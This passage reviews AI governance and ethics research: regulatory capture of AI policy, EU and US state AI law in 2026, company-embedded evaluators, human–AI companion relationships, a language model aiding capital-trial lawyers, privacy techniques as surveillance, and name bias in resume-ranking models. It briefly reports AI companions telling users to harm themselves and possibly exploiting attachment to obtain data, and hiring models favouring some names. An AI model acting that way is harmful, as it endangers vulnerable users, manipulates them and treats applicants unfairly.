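All three proposals assume that officials can act independently of the companies they oversee. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, examine how that could fail. Ezell also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*. The team held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence as important:

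- Setting the agenda (15), for example by arguing that regulation would cost the US its race with China, or by promoting companies' own safety policies as the standard.
- Advocacy (13), such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- Influence over academics (10), mainly through funding and access to computing power. AIES itself had AI companies among its sponsors.
- Managing information (9), by withholding facts about models or publicising only favourable ones.
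- Status (7), when officials defer to executives because of their fame or technical reputation.
- Influence over the media (7), for example through sponsored articles and events.

Most of the experts interviewed were more worried about weak rules, or none at all, than about the common fear that large companies will ask for strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three of the interviews covered the use of rules against competitors. Most of the experts also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it was. They count lobbying as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public.

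These channels would affect each proposal differently. A reporting system relies on companies to describe their own problems, so they could be selective about what they report. An approval agency would make decisions worth billions of dollars, and the companies it regulated would have reason to recruit its staff. If private auditors do the work, they have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

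*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator. It adds that lawyers, doctors and other professionals threatened by AI could also try to make such an agency serve their interests. But private bodies wouldn't clearly avoid this risk, since some experts in Wei's study thought companies could capture auditors and standards bodies too.

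The interviews are better for identifying channels than for measuring their influence. The sample was small and not random, and a count of 15 shows that many experts mentioned a channel but is weak evidence of how much it changed policy. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have shaped their answers.

In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 cases. Attempts to control the story, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, were among the most common. This fits the prominence of agenda-setting in the interviews. However, Birhane and colleagues use the word "capture" more freely, and a news report of a company's argument doesn't establish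 that the argument worked.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials depend less on companies to explain the technology. They also suggest independent funding for researchers and auditors, tighter rules on officials moving to industry, disclosure of lobbying, and a role for civil society before laws are drafted. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough. Limits on changing jobs also have a drawback, because government needs people who know the industry. One suggested remedy is to require companies to report information that officials can verify, so a well-enforced version of Kolt's scheme could reduce the industry influence that threatens it.

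### The law in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Yicai, describes the new powers. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order companies to correct problems and have a model taken off the market. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also examine a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

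This is still weaker than drug approval, because a developer doesn't have to wait for permission. The burden is on the AI Office to find a problem and act.

Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the earlier Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report such incidents directly to governments.

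California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines publication with confidential reporting. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which partly addresses the danger models pose before release. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It took effect in January 2026.

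New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires companies to get a model approved, and neither has adopted Kolt's proposal that rivals exchange safety information. The laws' similarities to the AIES papers don't show that legislators relied on the papers.

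US federal policy has moved away from binding rules. The reporting requirements in Biden's executive order ended when President Trump revoked it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A federal approval agency therefore looks unlikely soon.

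### Evaluators inside companies

Some companies have given outsiders much deeper access by agreement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is a clear improvement on METR's short review of Claude Opus 5.5 a month earlier, which Anthropic could edit. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

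OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These arrangements provide the access that Stein and colleagues consider necessary for the most serious tests, but the company still chooses the evaluator. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there. An AI company that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to renew the agreement.

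## The other prize papers and a study of bias in hiring

The papers on testing and regulation are mostly about the companies that build AI. The other three prize papers are about AI used as a companion, as a research tool for lawyers, and to track shoppers. This section also covers a paper on ranking job applicants, as an example of the programme's many papers on bias.

### Relationships with AI assistants

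The runner-up for best paper appears in the proceedings as *The Code That Binds Us*, though Das and Green listed it among the prizes as *Beyond Interaction*. In it, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues ask when a relationship between a person and an AI assistant becomes inappropriate. They define an assistant as a system that a user talks to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out tasks for that user over a long period.

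They think four features make these relationships new. An assistant talks like a person and can remember earlier conversations, so it may come to feel like a familiar acquaintance. It can act for the user, for instance through their inbox and calendar, without asking about each step. It also has no fixed role. A child who uses an AI tutor to learn coding may start confiding in it, although nobody designed it to give emotional support. And because one assistant can do many things, people may depend on it in several parts of their lives.

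To judge such relationships, Manzini and colleagues borrow four values from the ethics of human ones:

- **Benefit:** the burdens of the relationship should not consistently outweigh the benefits.
- **Flourishing:** it should leave people room to become who they want to be.
- **Autonomy:** people should act on their own motives, and their consent should be informed and free of coercion.
- **Care:** a party with power over someone who depends on them should attend to that person's needs.

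This standard is deliberately low. A relationship counts as appropriate if it violates none of the values, and people can decide for themselves what more they want from it.

Replika, an app that offers AI companions, shows how the values apply. Some users report psychological benefits, but one study found that companions sometimes answered yes when users asked whether they should harm themselves, which fails the test of benefit. One user liked having a partner with no family or friends to deal with. The worry about flourishing is that someone used to such an easy relationship may lose patience with people. Autonomy is at risk if a companion says it missed the user, because its maker could exploit the user's attachment to obtain private data. Replika's maker, Luka, withdrew some features in early 2023, and users compared the loss to losing a best friend. Manzini and colleagues think a company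 that meets such a need takes on a duty of care and should reduce the harm if it ends the service.

The same duty can arise without emotional attachment. A visually impaired person might turn down a place on a support programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the developer then discontinues the assistant, that person has neither the assistant nor the place on the programme.

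Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never design assistants to create emotional dependence, and that they test for it even when they did not intend it. The researchers acknowledge that companies have a commercial incentive to give users what they want in the short term. Five of the six researchers worked at Google, which makes AI assistants.

The most serious objection is to the analogy with human relationships. Manzini and colleagues assume that an assistant feels nothing, so it can't really care for anyone, and some people may want an AI because it isn't human. They reply that these differences create some of the risks. A user can't make an assistant feel guilty or afraid of losing a friend, so the usual checks on manipulation are missing.

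This reply works well for autonomy and care, but less well for flourishing. Disagreements with friends may build character, but it doesn't follow that software should supply them. An assistant that challenges its user for the user's own good could become paternalistic, and the paper leaves the balance between challenge and paternalism to later research. The paper's argument is theoretical, and its evidence about users comes from news reports and other people's studies.

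### Gendered language in death-penalty trials

In *Automate or Assist?*, the best student paper, Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could help lawyers find gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team obtained transcripts for all 47 cisgender women who were on death row in the United States in January 2024. They got them through contacts among defence lawyers, because buying a single transcript can cost thousands of dollars. They studied the eight that software had converted into text most cleanly, each between 1,126 and 3,415 pages long.

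Graduate assistants with legal backgrounds spent more than 300 hours marking language that described the defendant's emotions (or lack of them), sexualised her, portrayed her as greedy or manipulative, or called her a bad mother. On average, each theme appeared in at most about 0.3% of a transcript's sentences.

The task depends heavily on context. If a prosecutor asks about the defendant's demeanour, the exchange counts as neutral when the witness doesn't recall, but as a description of the defendant's emotions when the witness says she looked calm. The lawyers also heard a judgement in "she now goes and has another baby" but not in "she has another baby".

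The researchers trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, on seven transcripts and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on all eight. The model scored overlapping ten-sentence passages. A second program checked whether a passage was about the defendant or somebody else.

The model's results matched the assistants' labels poorly. Depending on the theme, the model found 25–48% of the sentences the assistants had marked, and only 6–27% of the passages it flagged contained a marked sentence. But the assistants had missed things too, so three lawyers who had defended clients in capital trials reviewed 116 passages on which the model and an assistant disagreed, without knowing which had flagged each passage.

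| Theme | Lawyers agreed with the model | Passages flagged only by the model that lawyers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 16 of 28 (57%) | 16 of 22 |
| Betrayal of gender norms | 14 of 32 (44%) | 13 of 24 |
| Bad mother | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 18 |
| Hypersexualisation | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0 of 24 |

The lawyers saw only disagreements, and the model had scored most of the passages highly, so these figures are not accuracy rates. They do show that the model was useful for some themes, and it found 31 relevant passages that a trained reader had overlooked. It did worst on sexualised language, where the lawyers often needed to know more about the case, such as how the people mentioned were related.

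Wen-Yi and colleagues favour assistance over automation, partly because the model made many mistakes and partly because the lawyers didn't want to hand over responsibility. The lawyers found even the mistakes helpful. Reviewing them led the team to add a category for descriptions of a defendant as remorseless, and to separate facts from value judgements in cases where the victim was the defendant's child. One lawyer said the disagreements were a reminder of possible personal biases.

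The argument from mistakes has weakened with time. LEGAL-BERT was a small model even in 2024, and the team didn't use the more capable GPT-3.5 on real transcripts for privacy reasons. GPT-3.5 did fairly well on a few invented examples. Only one assistant labelled each transcript, so it is hard to say how far the model fell short of a person without knowing how often two trained readers would have agreed. The argument from responsibility is more durable because it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

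The lawyers said they would rather read irrelevant passages than miss relevant ones, but the model missed more than half of the marked sentences for every theme. Some of the marked sentences were trivial, because assistants occasionally marked whole conversations, including one-word answers. A lawyer could safely use this model as a second reader, but not to decide which pages to skip.

### Privacy techniques and surveillance

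Data protection laws mostly cover personal data, information that identifies or could identify someone. Companies have fewer duties once data counts as anonymous. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, the student runner-up, argue that this lets companies learn more about people while complying with the law. They assume that privacy techniques work as promised.

The paper's main example is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google customer data so that Google could learn whether its online adverts led to purchases in shops. A technique called private set intersection makes this kind of deal possible. One company holds an encrypted list of people who saw an advert, and the other holds an encrypted list of people who bought the product. The companies compute the overlap together without seeing each other's lists.

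Google said its technology stopped both sides from seeing each other's identifiable information. That protects customers against leaks and may also keep the calculation outside the scope of data protection law. But Google still gains a link between what people see online and what they buy in person. The privacy protection made this tracking practical. Without it, the companies might never have made the link, because sharing raw data would have been risky and would have meant giving away something valuable.

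Other techniques can blur who is responsible. In federated learning, a phone trains a model on its owner's data and sends the company only the resulting adjustments. Under EU law, the owner might then count as a party that processes the data, which would mean that people are formally collecting data about themselves.

One could object that learning a total isn't surveillance, because if Google learns only how many viewers of an advert bought the product, it hasn't learned what any one of them did. Yew and colleagues answer that patterns learned from a group help companies target individuals, including people who were never in the data. This is true, but it stretches the idea of surveillance to cover a lot of ordinary statistics. The legal argument is also tentative. The paper cites no ruling that the Mastercard deal escaped data protection law, and notes that the rules on what counts as anonymous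 are unsettled.

The paper's own counterexample suggests that a better dividing line is whether people and companies have a say in how their data is used. Researchers in Boston used closely related techniques to measure wage gaps by race and gender across many employers. The employers chose to contribute their figures and knew in advance which calculations the researchers would run. Shoppers had no comparable say in what Google and Mastercard did.

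Yew and colleagues therefore want limits on what companies may calculate, how often and for how long, even when the data isn't personal. They also propose a duty towards everyone a system is used on, whether or not it was trained on their data. They suggest that security specialists help draft privacy laws, because these specialists are practised at finding loopholes.

### How a language model ranks resumes

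Some language models convert a document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, instead of generating text. Documents on similar subjects get similar embeddings, so an employer could use such a model to rank resumes by how closely they match a job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tests whether an applicant's name affects this ranking.

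They used three freely available models, all built on Mistral-7B. They scored each resume by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the job description's, with a higher score meaning a closer match, and averaged the score over ten wordings of the instruction given to the model. As a check, they confirmed that resumes scored higher for jobs in their own occupation than for other jobs.

The researchers collected 554 real resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to schoolteachers. They added a name to the top of each resume and changed nothing else. The surname was always Williams, because a person with that surname is about as likely to be Black as White. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

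Matching each resume with every job description in its occupation gave 39,814 pairs. With 80 names for each pair, that made about 3.2 million resume-job comparisons per model. For each job, Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% of resumes and tested whether the groups appeared equally often among them. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison in the table.

| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
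|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

(The figures in the first row can't all be exact, since 8.6% of 27 tests is not a whole number.)

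Male names had the advantage overall, but testing race and gender together showed that this did not hold for every group. Black male names did worst, usually ranking below Black female names, and results for White male and White female names differed in fewer than half of the tests.

The biggest weakness of the headline 85.1% result is that it depends on how common the names are. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore be reacting largely to how familiar a name is, so 85.1% isn't a pure measure of how they treat race. Applicants with unfamiliar names would still be at a disadvantage, and in the United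 States those applicants may more often be Black.

### What the simulation leaves out

The study involved no employers or actual hiring decisions. The groups were equal in size and had identical qualifications, whereas real applicants differ in ways that could outweigh the effect of a name. The researchers also shortened long resumes and did not test any commercial hiring product. Removing names would not necessarily solve the problem, because schools, addresses and word choice can also signal race or gender.

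The percentages also measure only how often a preference was statistically significant, not how large it was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to measure size. It compared how often White and Black men ranked among the top 50 candidates in each screening by GritLM, one of the three models. On average, the less favoured group was selected at 76% of the other group's rate. In the US, a ratio below 80% is often treated as a sign of discrimination, and 55% of screenings fell below that threshold. Only 21% fell below a stricter threshold of about 67%.

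The original paper reported a preference for White men in every test of this pair of groups. Both results can be true, since a small but consistent preference will show up in every large test without being severe in each individual screening. The later figures are more informative for an employer or a regulator.

### Newer models and human recruiters

The largest follow-up, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), used a different method, asking 14 chat models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one applicant at a time. For each model, the study used 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White.

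GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a yes answer for White names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black names. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

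This doesn't refute Wilson and Caliskan, because a model that answers questions has usually had further training on how to behave, and the embedding models do a different job. The claim that bias reversed between generations also rests on a single model from 2023. Still, we can't assume that today's chat models share the bias of the resume rankers from 2024. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

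Comparing groups only with each other can miss an effect that they all share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared resumes with names to identical resumes without them. One model marked down an underqualified applicant whenever the resume had a name, whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person.

Employers usually say that a person makes the final decision, so it matters how people respond to a biased ranking. Wilson and Caliskan studied this with Mattea Sim and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva in *No Thoughts Just AI* (cited in *Resume-ing Control*, 2026). *BiasLab* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

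The hiring experiment complicates the case *Automate or Assist?* makes for assistance. The lawyers in that study judged each passage before seeing the model's decision, so they couldn't simply copy it, whereas the participants in the hiring experiment saw the recommendation first. A human check is worth much more if the person forms a view independently.

Evidence from a real recruitment platform also favours human effort. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches of a CV database by recruiters, automatic matching, and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the purely automatic ones, and became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated.

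Few laws require anyone to check these systems, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) pointed out in a Brookings Institution policy summary. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. That case could produce records of how a commercial product treated real people, which the simulations lack.
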